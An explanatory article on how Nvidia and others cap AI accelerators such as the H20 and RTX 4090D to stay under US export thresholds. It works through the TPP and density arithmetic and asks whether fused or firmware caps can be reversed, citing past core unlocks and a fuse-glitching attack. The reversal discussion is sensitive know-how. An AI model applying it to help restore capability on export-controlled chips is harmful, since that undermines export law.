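# How chip makers limit AI accelerators to meet export rules, and whether the limits can be undone

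## What the export thresholds measure and where a chip can be limited

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest seller. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule. BIS set numerical thresholds, and vendors responded by selling versions of their chips that stay below them, called compliant parts. A cap is whatever holds a compliant part's performance below what its silicon could deliver.

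Some caps are much harder to undo than others. A software setting and an omitted circuit can produce the same figure on a datasheet, but a buyer might be able to undo only the software setting, because the omitted circuit isn't on the chip. The vendor's choice of cap depends largely on what the thresholds measure, which the US government has changed more than once, in published rules and in notices to individual companies.

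### The parts of an accelerator

The die is the single piece of silicon on which a chip's circuits are made. On a large Nvidia GPU, a hundred or more copies of one processing core, the streaming multiprocessor (SM), fill much of the die. Each SM contains tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the results. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so a chip's peak AI performance is roughly the number of working SMs, times the multiply-and-add steps each SM completes per clock cycle, times the clock frequency. A vendor can limit performance by lowering any of these three factors.

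The SMs get their data from memory chips outside the die. On data-centre parts this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package, connected to the die by many parallel channels. Memory bandwidth depends on how many channels are in use and how fast each one runs. It matters most when a trained model is generating text, because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory repeatedly while doing fairly little arithmetic on them, and the tensor cores are often idle until data arrive. A chip with modest compute and fast memory can therefore still run models well.

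Large models also need many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's GPUs do this over NVLink, a high-speed connection made up of several separate links. A vendor can leave some of these links off or run them more slowly.

Two layers of software control this hardware, and either can limit its performance. Firmware is low-level software stored on the card or loaded into the chip's own controllers. It handles tasks including start-up and setting clock speeds and power limits. The driver runs on the host computer and operates the GPU. The die also has fuses, which can be programmed only once and record settings such as which units are disabled.

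### Total processing performance and performance density

The main export measure of compute is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The calculation adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is often the TOPS or teraFLOPS figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication.

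Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both formats usually give the same TPP. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's formats give different values, the highest one counts. Only dense operations count, which excludes the higher "sparse" figure that vendors often advertise. That figure assumes that many matrix entries are zero and that the chip can skip them.

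BIS's other measure is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes the full area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern high-end chips. The definition does not subtract disabled circuits, so an SM that is switched off adds nothing to TPP but still counts toward the area by which BIS divides TPP.

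A hypothetical chip has 100 SMs on a die of 800 square millimetres. Each SM completes 2,000 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, so the chip completes 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP is 2 × 300 × 16 = 9,600, and its performance density is 9,600 ÷ 800 = 12. Each SM contributes 96 points of TPP, so if the vendor disables all but 24 SMs, TPP falls to 2,304 and performance density to 2.88.

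For TPP, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes that a chip's rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its product literature, rather than relying on tests of a running chip. How much of that peak a real workload reaches depends on memory, links and software, which TPP doesn't measure.

### October 2022: compute and links together

The 2022 rule created a new entry on the US control list, with the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. A chip fell under it only if it met two conditions at once:

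- an aggregate transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs
- processing performance of 4,800 or more, in bit length multiplied by TOPS (the direct ancestor of TPP)

BIS did not count traffic to and from volatile memory toward the limit of 600 gigabytes per second, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip reached it. The transfer-rate condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that rate, wording that is clearly relevant to caps an owner could lift.

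The first threshold covered only chips that met both conditions, so a vendor could avoid it by missing one. Slowing the links sacrificed less performance than reducing compute. A GPU with slower links computes as fast as before on its own. It loses performance only when many GPUs work on one job, and the loss depends on how often they exchange data. Nvidia took this approach with the A800, a version of its A100 with reduced NVLink bandwidth but unchanged SMs, tensor cores and memory.

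The 2022 text also made a chip's score ambiguous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output. Tensor cores commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32-bit form, so a literal reading could double a chip's score. Commenters told BIS that there were several ways to do the calculation. The 2023 definition removes this ambiguity by using only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

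### October 2023: compute and density

A year later BIS had concluded that some chips below the 2022 line "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips above it. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer rate from 3A090 and wrote two new paragraphs, effective on 17 November 2023. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
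- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and less than 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 and less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2 and less than 5.92

The paragraphs overlap, so the bands below are arranged by TPP to show what the rules leave unrestricted. These bands are for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

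| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Outside 3A090 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
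| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |

BIS added a density limit because, with a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could combine a larger number of smaller data-centre chips to match the performance of the restricted ones. Small, efficient chips have high performance per square millimetre, so a density limit covers them.

A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside 3A090 only if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres of silicon (2,400 ÷ 3.2). That is a very large die for a chip of that speed, close to the limit of roughly 858 square millimetres that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. At a TPP of 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, so the chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres, which is too large for a single die. A single-die data-centre chip can therefore stay outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,400.

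Because performance density is TPP divided by the whole die area, the rule favours a large die with most of its cores switched off over a small die with all of them running, even at the same TPP. The invented chip, with 24 of its 100 SMs running on an 800-square-millimetre die, has a TPP of 2,304 and a density of 2.88, which puts it outside 3A090. A compact chip with the same 24 SMs on 240 square millimetres would have the same TPP but a density of 9.6, so it would fall under 3A090.a. To fall outside 3A090, it would have to drop to 16 SMs and a TPP of 1,536. BIS probably did not intend this advantage for large dies. Nvidia's H20, a heavily cut-down data-centre GPU for China, fits the pattern.

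The second set of thresholds therefore moved the cap from the links to the SMs and tensor cores. Because 3A090 no longer limited transfer rate and still did not limit memory bandwidth, a vendor could reduce compute and keep both fast memory and full-speed NVLink.

The rules are looser for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. 3A090 does not apply to such a chip if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Above 4,800 the chip falls under 3A090, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a shipment to China, the exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the notice. BIS opened the same exception to data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a could not use it for shipments to China, and their licence applications faced a presumption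 of denial. The status of a mid-range GPU can therefore depend on whether the vendor designs or markets it for data centres, as well as on its hardware.

A chip outside 3A090 can still be subject to export controls. Another entry, 3A991.p, has covered chips with as little as 8 TOPS since 2022, but its anti-terrorism controls target destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Separate restrictions apply to particular users and uses. For ordinary commercial sales to China, vendors design chips to fall outside 3A090.

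### The 2025 notices and the position in December 2026

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government had told it to obtain a licence before exporting the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination of the two. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. The government imposed both requirements by notifying the vendors individually, so it did not have to change the text of 3A090.

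The choice of measures makes sense because the 2023 thresholds did not limit memory or link speed. The H20 had little compute for its size, but it had fast memory and fast links, which a chip needs to generate text from large models. Under the notices, a chip could pass the TPP and density tests and still need a licence. To meet the new limits as well, a vendor would have to use fewer memory channels, fit a slower type of memory, or slow the links again, as under the 2022 rules.

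The published regulations now cover memory bandwidth too. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed case-by-case review of licence applications to export chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip with a TPP well above 4,800 still needs a licence, even if it falls below both limits.

The 2023 thresholds appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. A February 2025 correction from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), restates 3A090 with the same TPP and density figures for paragraphs .a and .b. The most recent change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It extends licence requirements to five more countries with a high risk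 of diversion and to data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), lists no change to the per-chip thresholds.

BIS does not routinely publish notices like the 2025 ones, so an outsider cannot simply look up whether the bandwidth criteria still apply to a given vendor.

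The November rule adds a threshold for whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the control on remote access applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one site or across linked sites. That equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

One test in the current rules counts transistors, so performance caps don't affect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, and disabling an SM changes neither number. Approved chip designers can rebut the presumption more easily by supplying a datasheet or other attestation of TPP and performance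 density, so the decision for their chips again depends on stated performance.

### Configured performance and dormant capability

A part's configured performance is what it delivers as sold. Its dormant capability is performance that is present in the silicon but switched off or held back at sale. The invented chip with 24 active SMs has a configured TPP of 2,304 and a dormant TPP of up to 7,296. The dormant figure is an upper bound because some of the disabled SMs may be defective. The compact chip with 24 SMs has the same configured TPP but no disabled SMs.

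The two chips could look identical on a datasheet but still differ in ways that matter for export policy. If a buyer could reverse the cap on the large die, that chip would go from below every threshold in 3A090 to as much as twice the highest one, while the compact chip could not make a comparable jump.

Vendors have four main ways to make a compliant part. They can disable SMs on a full-size die, cut chip-to-chip links or memory channels, restrict intact hardware through firmware and the driver, or build a smaller or separate design. The last option requires a new tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory, which then makes new masks for it. A new design costs far more and takes much longer than changing a setting, but it is the only option that can leave little or no dormant capability in the chip.

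A vendor can enforce a limit on the same part of a chip in different ways. A fuse might record that an SM is disabled, or firmware might leave it off at start-up. A link might be slow because of a setting, or missing because the board has no wiring for it. The thresholds influence which part the vendor limits, but whether a buyer can remove the limit depends mostly on how the vendor enforces it.

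## Disabling cores on a full-size die

The most direct way to lower a chip's TPP is to sell it with some of its SMs switched off. Nvidia did this for China with an established technique. Chip makers have disabled parts of their dies for decades, because large dies often have manufacturing flaws and a GPU with a few bad cores is still worth selling. To meet an export cap this way, the vendor can reuse the same tests, fuses and dies, but it switches off many more cores than the flaws require.

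### Spare cores

A factory makes many copies of a die on one silicon wafer. Every wafer has some flaws, such as broken wires or short circuits. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw, and fewer large dies fit on a wafer, so a big GPU would be very expensive if its maker threw away every flawed die. An Nvidia patent by Nickolls (2005), *Defect tolerant redundancy*, describes the usual remedy, which is to build more copies of a repeated circuit than the product needs and then route signals around the bad ones.

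By a rough calculation, Nvidia would have to discard more than half of its H100 dies if they had no spare cores. The die, called the GH100, measures 814 square millimetres, or 8.14 square centimetres. Suppose flaws land at random, at an average of 0.1 per square centimetre (an illustrative figure, not the factory's own). The average die then has about 0.8 flaws, and about 44% of dies (e^−0.81) have none. Only about one die in 45,000 has more than six flaws, so a handful of spare cores would save nearly every die whose flaws fell inside the cores.

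Even the flagship H100 uses a GH100 die with some parts disabled. Nvidia arranges the die's SMs in pairs called texture processing clusters (TPCs) and groups the pairs into GPU processing clusters (GPCs). According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU Architecture*, a full GH100 has 8 GPCs with 9 TPCs each, for a total of 144 SMs. The SXM version of the H100, made for large servers, has 132 SMs enabled, and the version on a standard PCIe card has 114. Both versions use only five of the die's six connections for memory stacks.

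Nvidia has kept the practice in its newer chips. The B200 combines two dies, and Nvidia enables 74 of the 80 SMs on each (Chips and Cheese, *Nvidia's B200*).

### Testing, fuses and start-up

Manufacturers begin testing dies while they are still on the wafer, a stage called wafer sort. Test equipment checks each repeated block on each die. In the procedure Nickolls describes, a product needs M working blocks and the die has M + N. If more than N blocks fail, the manufacturer rejects the die. Otherwise the equipment records the locations of the failures, for example by blowing fuses on the die. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer apart, packages the good dies and tests them again.

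Blowing a fuse usually means driving enough current through a tiny link to permanently change its electrical resistance. Each fuse holds one bit, so a row of them can serve as a mask that marks which TPCs should stay off. Fuses hold other information too. An Nvidia Linux driver for Tegra processors lists fuse registers for the factory, the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer.

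When the chip powers on, a small controller reads the fuses and copies their values into registers, which the rest of the chip can read quickly. Switchbrew, a community wiki about the Nintendo Switch, documents such a controller in the console's Tegra processor. That controller passes through a reset state and then loads the fuse values row by row.

In Nickolls's design, the stored bits control selector switches at the inputs and outputs of each group of blocks. The switches steer data past a bad block to a good neighbour, and their settings normally stay fixed while the chip runs. The chip can also stop the bad block's clock and disconnect its power.

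The chip then gives software a list of working cores with no gaps. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (2023), compared two copies of the same Nvidia graphics card. Each had nine working TPCs out of ten, but a different TPC was missing on each, and the chip had renumbered the remaining nine from 0 to 8. Bakita and Anderson also found a way for a program to choose which TPCs it runs on, but it can't select a disabled TPC because only the working ones have numbers.

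How firm the cap is depends on what stops someone from changing the mask. For Nvidia GPUs from roughly 2006 to 2010, envytools' reverse-engineered *PFUSE* documentation lists a TPC disable mask among the factory-set values that software cannot override. After setting these values, the factory can prevent later writes by blowing the power supply or data lines of the circuit that writes them. Nvidia's own documentation describes a similar restriction on another class of fuses, which records the security level of its firmware. Nvidia burns these fuses on its production line, and software cannot program them.

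Nobody appears to have published the equivalent details for the GH100. Nvidia very probably still uses fuses to disable its SMs, given how long it has done so, but this is an inference from older chips and patents.

Software can disable cores as well as fuses can. On Thor, a newer Nvidia chip, software can cut power to whole GPCs with a mask, as a user describes in the developer-forum thread *Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?*. The user was trying to save electricity, so it was useful that the setting could be reversed, but that would be a serious weakness in an export cap. Counting the active SMs does not reveal whether fuses or software disabled the rest.

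### One die, several products

After testing, the manufacturer sorts the dies by what works, which the industry calls binning. Nvidia's GP106, a consumer die with ten TPCs, became at least three products. Bakita and Anderson give the sorting rule:

- no defective TPCs: GeForce GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory
- at most one: GeForce GTX 1060 with 3 GB
- at most two: Quadro P2000, a workstation card

Floorsweeping means switching off a chip's defective parts and selling the rest. A core can count as defective even if it gives correct answers, because it may be too slow or use too much power for the product. According to SemiAccurate, a trade publication, manufacturers sort on several measures at once, such as how many cores reach a given speed within a given power limit, and can disable the parts that fall short.

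Manufacturers also disable working cores, partly to keep a product uniform. Buyers of an H100 expect 132 SMs, so if a die has 140 good ones, Nvidia has to leave eight idle. Nickolls's patent covers this case too. If a group has no bad block, the chip leaves a default block unused. Manufacturers can also disable good cores to meet demand when customers want more of the cheaper product than flawed dies can supply.

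Chip makers occasionally sort dies incorrectly. In February 2025, some of Nvidia's RTX 50 graphics cards turned out to have too few working ROPs, the units that write finished pixels to memory. TechPowerUp (2025) reported that a Zotac card with this fault had passed quality checks at both Nvidia and Zotac. A finished card can therefore have a different number of active units than its datasheet lists without the vendor noticing.

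### The H20 and its die area

The H20 has far more cores disabled than an ordinary product. It uses the same GH100 die as the H100, but reportedly only 78 of the die's 144 SMs are enabled. That leaves 66 disabled, compared with 12 on the H100 SXM.

Nvidia never published the H20's core count. The figure of 78 comes from an entry in the results database of Geekbench, a benchmarking program, which Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The performance figures are firmer, since they come from Nvidia's specifications: 148 teraflops in dense 16-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP16) and 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. With these figures the export calculation is short:

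TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090, because its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit for data-centre chips and its density is below the 3.2 limit. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4.

The H20 passes the density test only because its idle silicon counts toward the area. Nvidia could trim the H20's GH100 die by only about 74 square millimetres, or 9%, before the chip needed a licence. The patent application *Defective Chip Processing Method* (2022) proposes cutting the dead part off a flawed GPU with a laser or saw, because switched-off silicon still leaks power. Cutting off much of the H20's idle silicon would ensure that part could never be switched back on, but it would also push the chip over the density limit.

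The L20, another data-centre part for China, comes even closer to the density limit. Nvidia made it from the AD102, a die of about 609 square millimetres that it also uses in consumer cards. The L20 performs 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second (*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, arthurchiao.art, 2023), which gives a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. On the larger GH100, Nvidia reached the TPP limit before the density limit. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the new parts as perfectly straddling the line on both measures, and the calculations support that description.

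Most of the H20's 66 idle SMs are probably healthy, so they count as dormant capability. The calculation above suggests that flaws alone would rarely disable nearly half of a die's cores. Still, Nvidia may well sell its worst GH100 dies as H20s. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* suggests that Nvidia had enough flawed dies in stock to turn into H20s. The same article says that Chinese companies had ordered around 700,000 H20s by the summer of 2025 and that Nvidia had placed an order for 300,000 more. Flawed dies seem unlikely to account for that many H20s, but Nvidia has published no breakdown.

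The H20's memory also limits how many rejected dies Nvidia can use. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while the H100 has 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes per second. These figures are consistent with six memory stacks on the H20 and five on the H100, since each stack would then provide 16 GB and about 0.67 terabytes per second on both chips. If so, a die with one bad memory connection could become an H100 but not an H20, however many of its SMs worked.

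Zhang, writing for Tencent Technology in 2023, estimated that the materials for an H20 cost almost as much as those for an H100, though the H20 delivers only about 15% of the computing performance.

How much performance a buyer loses depends on the workload. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) compares the two chips by their ridge points, which are peak compute divided by memory bandwidth. A program that performs fewer operations per byte read than a chip's ridge point is limited by memory rather than compute. At 8-bit precision, the H20's ridge point is 296 ÷ 4.0, or 74 operations per byte, and the H100's is about 590. Below 74, memory limits both chips, so the H20's lower compute barely matters. Generating text usually falls in this range. Processing a long prompt requires far more operations per byte, so the H20 is much slower at it.

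Patel and his co-authors say the H20 runs language models more than 20% faster than the H100. This is plausible for text generation, since it is close to the H20's 19% lead in memory bandwidth. It would not hold for training, which needs far more arithmetic per byte of data moved.

### The slower tensor cores

Switching off SMs explains less than half of the H20's cut. The H100 delivers 989 teraflops of dense FP16 from its tensor cores, a figure that *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) also uses. Dividing by the number of SMs gives:

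- H100: 989 ÷ 132 ≈ 7.5 teraflops per SM
- H20: 148 ÷ 78 ≈ 1.9 teraflops per SM

At the H100's rate, the H20's 78 SMs would deliver about 585 teraflops. The TPP would be about 9,400, nearly twice the 4,800 threshold. The actual H20 has only a quarter of that, so Nvidia must have slowed the tensor cores in the SMs that still run. (Some published comparisons hide this. Tom's Hardware lists the H100's FP16 rate as 495 teraflops, which is its rate in a different format, TF32. With that figure the gap between the chips looks half as large as it is.)

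A lower clock frequency cannot explain the H20's low tensor performance, because it would slow everything in the SM. The H20 is rated at 44 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the tensor cores, and the H100 at 67. Per SM, the H20's rating is slightly higher. In Geekbench's general-purpose test, the H20 scored 248,992, or 71% of the 352,212 scored by a 132-SM H100, whereas its tensor performance is 15% of the H100's.

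The 32-bit figure does not quite match the reported core count. At the H100's clock, 44 teraflops would require about 87 SMs rather than the reported 78. The H20 may run at a higher clock, or Nvidia may have calculated its specification from a slightly different configuration. Neither explanation changes the conclusion about the tensor cores. If core count alone explained the 148 teraflops, the H20 would have only 20 SMs, which would deliver about 10 teraflops of 32-bit arithmetic rather than 44.

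Those 20 full-speed SMs would have had a TPP of just under 2,400, so Nvidia could have made a compliant part that way. But the tensor cores set the H20's TPP, while its 32-bit arithmetic scores only 44 × 32, or 1,408. Nvidia probably slowed the tensor cores instead because it could then keep almost four times as many SMs for everything else a program does.

Double-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, fell even further, from 34 teraflops on the H100 to 1. The export formula may be part of the reason, since it multiplies by bit length. The H100's tensor cores reach about 67 teraflops at 64 bits. At the same rate per SM, 78 SMs would have a TPP of around 2,500 from double precision alone, which is over the limit. Nvidia reduced double precision much more than it needed to get under the limit, and the thresholds do not explain the extra reduction.

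Nvidia does not appear to have explained how it lowered the tensor rate. According to a post in the developer-forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, an SM in the V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, performs 1,024 tensor operations per clock cycle. An H100 SM performs about 4,096. Assuming the H20 runs at the H100's clock, each of its SMs performs about 1,040, very close to a quarter of the H100's rate. Each GH100 SM has four tensor cores, so Nvidia may have disabled three in every SM. It could equally have left all four on and let them start a new operation only once every four cycles.

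The timing helps to rule out a new design. The United States announced the new thresholds on 17 October 2023, and by 9 November Patel and his co-authors had reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, making a 4-nanometre chip takes about three months even after the design is finished. The samples therefore almost certainly came from existing dies or masks, unless Nvidia had started work on a new design well before the announcement.

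Zhang reached the same view in 2023 and guessed that lasers or similar tools cut connections after the wafer was made, in combination with modified firmware. Zhang treated the tensor cores as an open question and offered no direct evidence for the cuts. Cutting connections in dozens of SMs on every die seems laborious when the GPU already has fuses for the purpose, but a fuse setting for the tensor rate and a firmware-only limit are also guesses.

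Whether fuses or firmware set the tensor rate matters because that rate is the larger part of the cap. If someone restored the H20 to 132 SMs but the tensor cores stayed slow, its TPP would be about 4,000, which is enough for 3A090.b to cover it but still below 4,800. Restoring only the tensor rate would raise the TPP to about 9,400 without enabling any more SMs. Flaws in the silicon might account for some of the idle SMs, but they could not have slowed the tensor cores by the same factor in every H20. Most of the disabled capability therefore probably still works, and flaws would do little to prevent its restoration. If fuses set the rate, the cap is likely to be as durable as the disabled SMs, but if firmware sets it, anyone who defeats the firmware's protection could remove the cap.

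### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a consumer graphics card for China, is a simpler case. The ordinary RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, above the limit of 4,800 that applies to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia got below it by reducing the number of active SMs from 128 to 114, out of 144 on the AD102 die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's sanctions-compliant 4090D gaming GPU for China is overclockable* sets out the inputs. Each SM has four tensor cores, each tensor core performs 256 operations per cycle, and the rated boost clock is 2.52 GHz:

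114 × 4 × 256 × 2.52 billion ≈ 294 teraflops

TPP = 294.2 × 16 ≈ 4,707

With 116 SMs the card would have come in at about 4,790, still under the limit, so Nvidia left itself one TPC of margin. It did not slow the tensor cores, as the rates per SM show:

| Part | SMs enabled | Dense FP16 teraflops | Teraflops per SM | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 132 of 144 | 989 | 7.5 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 78 of 144 | 148 | 1.9 | 2,368 |
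| RTX 4090 | 128 of 144 | 330 | 2.6 | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090D | 114 of 144 | 294 | 2.6 | 4,707 |

Nvidia added several measures to stop owners from turning the card back into an RTX 4090. TechPowerUp reported at launch that the 4090D had its own chip code and device ID, performance limiters in the firmware and driver, and tighter limits on overclocking, which means running a chip above its rated clock. A device ID is a 16-bit number that software uses to identify the product. The 4090D's different number prevents owners from installing the RTX 4090's firmware on it. Some device IDs are harder to change than others. The patent *Setting a PCIe Device ID* (2017) describes numbers built into the circuit, stored in fuses or overridden by software. The ID protects the firmware limits, but the missing SMs are a separate obstacle, and installing the RTX 4090's firmware would not by itself restore them.

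The cut reduced performance only slightly. TechPowerUp reported that in the first review, by the Chinese site Expreview, the 4090D was 5% to 6% slower than the RTX 4090 across sixteen games and about 10% slower in one image-generation test.

Owners can make up some of the difference by raising the clock speed, without enabling more SMs. HKEPC, a Hong Kong review site, overclocked an Asus 4090D by 200 MHz and sped up its memory. The card's scores in two graphics benchmarks rose by about 9%, enough for HKEPC to conclude that it could match a standard RTX 4090. It also drew up to 558 watts, above its 425-watt rating. These graphics tests don't establish how much AI performance the card gained or whether it would stay stable through days of training.

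Other cards had less overclocking headroom. Expreview also overclocked a Galax model by 200 MHz before software blocked any further increase. TechPowerUp reported that a Zotac model with an elaborate cooling and power system gained only 3.7% in performance. The headroom seems to depend on the card and its software limits as much as on the chip.

The 4090D can exceed a TPP of 4,800 with little or no overclocking, because it needs a clock of only about 2.57 GHz, 50 MHz above its rated boost. Tom's Hardware measured an ordinary RTX 4090 running games at 2.74 GHz and above without overclocking. At 2.74 GHz, a 4090D would have a TPP of about 5,100. This does not change its classification, because BIS uses the manufacturer's rated figures. The cap on the 4090D is therefore partly nominal, whereas the H20 would need to run at twice its rated speed to reach 4,800.

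## Whether disabled units can be switched back on

Fuses probably hold the H20's 66 idle SMs off, and most of those SMs probably work. Whether a buyer could get them back depends on three separate questions:

- Can anyone restore a blown fuse?
- Can anyone make the chip ignore the fuse, or act on different values?
- Does the disabled unit work?

The main security risk is that an attacker could make the chip run as if a blown fuse were intact. The fuse itself is very hard to repair, but an attacker needs only one flaw in the circuits or firmware that act on it.

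How much an attacker gains by switching a disabled unit back on depends on whether the unit works, which is mainly a matter of manufacturing yield. If a vendor disables only defective streaming multiprocessors (SMs), it loses little when the lock fails. If it disables working SMs to get under an export threshold, only the lock keeps the chip under that threshold.

### Repairing a fuse

An ordinary fuse conducts until the factory blows it, while an antifuse starts as an insulator and conducts once programmed. Neither change can practically be reversed. Kate (2026), a hardware researcher who attacked the fuses of an Nvidia die, agrees in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that nobody can economically "unblow" a fuse.

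In principle, a laboratory could rewire the circuit around the fuse. Zhang says the cost of editing individual transistors became "far out of reach" once chip makers moved to FinFETs, the three-dimensional transistors in modern chips. Zhang's account relies partly on rumour, but the conclusion seems right. Re-enabling the H20's disabled cores this way would probably mean altering dozens of fuse bits on every die without damaging the wiring above them.

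Fuses stop someone from clearing a bit that the factory has set, but they don't stop anyone from setting more bits. Kate argues that in a secure design, blowing a fuse should only make the chip more restricted, but Nvidia did not follow that rule on at least one data-centre die.

### Caps that were only settings

Whether a disabled unit works when it is switched back on depends heavily on the silicon. AMD made the Phenom II X3, a three-core processor, from a four-core die. Early in 2009, owners discovered that a motherboard option intended for overclocking could turn on the fourth core. If that core worked, the $135 processor performed much like one that cost $190.

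Where AMD stored the limit is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* called the mechanism a mystery, and two motherboard makers that supported the unlock would not explain it. A motherboard could evidently override whatever AMD had recorded on the chip.

The motherboard maker ASRock told Tom's Hardware that in its own tests, roughly a third of the processors unlocked and ran stably, a third unlocked but were unstable, and a third did not unlock. According to TechPowerUp's *Motherboard Vendors Confirm Phenom II X3 Core Unlock, Luck Needed* (2009), success depended on the motherboard, the production batch and whether the disabled core was fit to run.

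TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 from Week 51 Batch Successfully Unlocks Fourth Core* (2009) reports that AMD asked motherboard makers to withdraw the firmware that unlocked the X3's fourth core. AMD told Tom's Hardware that it had no plans to remove the overclocking feature, but one motherboard maker said AMD was pressing it for an immediate update. The pressure did not work for long, if at all. Months later, TechPowerUp reported that a board for AMD's newest desktop platform could restore both missing cores on a two-core Phenom II.

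Shimpi (2010), in *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555*, also restored both disabled cores on a two-core model. In one test, video encoding speed nearly doubled, from 10.9 to 21.1 frames per second. Shimpi attributes the healthy cores to improvements in AMD's manufacturing, which left too few flawed dies to meet demand for the cheaper product.

AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card could be unlocked far more reliably. *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod* (W1zzard, 2010) explains that AMD could disable a GPU's arithmetic units by blowing fuses, which W1zzard believed nobody could reverse, or by changing a setting in the card's firmware. AMD normally kept the firmware method for samples and review cards, but the first HD 6950s in shops used it too. Owners could therefore restore the disabled units by installing firmware from the more expensive HD 6970, and the two cards then performed alike at the same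 clock speeds.

Readers sent W1zzard results for 696 cards:

| Outcome | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked and worked | 672 | 96.6% |
| Unlocked but showed rendering errors | 23 | 3.3% |
| Did not unlock | 1 | 0.1% |

Owners who succeeded may have been more likely to report it, and games are a weak test because a player may not notice a few wrong pixels. Even so, 97% is very different from ASRock's one in three. The most likely reason is that AMD had disabled mostly healthy units on the HD 6950, whereas many of the Phenom II's disabled cores had real defects.

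It's unclear whether AMD later moved the HD 6950's limit into fuses. In September 2011, the forum user elgrandeburro wrote in *Successfully Unlocked* that most buyers of one later Sapphire version seemed unable to restore its disabled units. That would fit a move to fuses, but elgrandeburro's own card did unlock.

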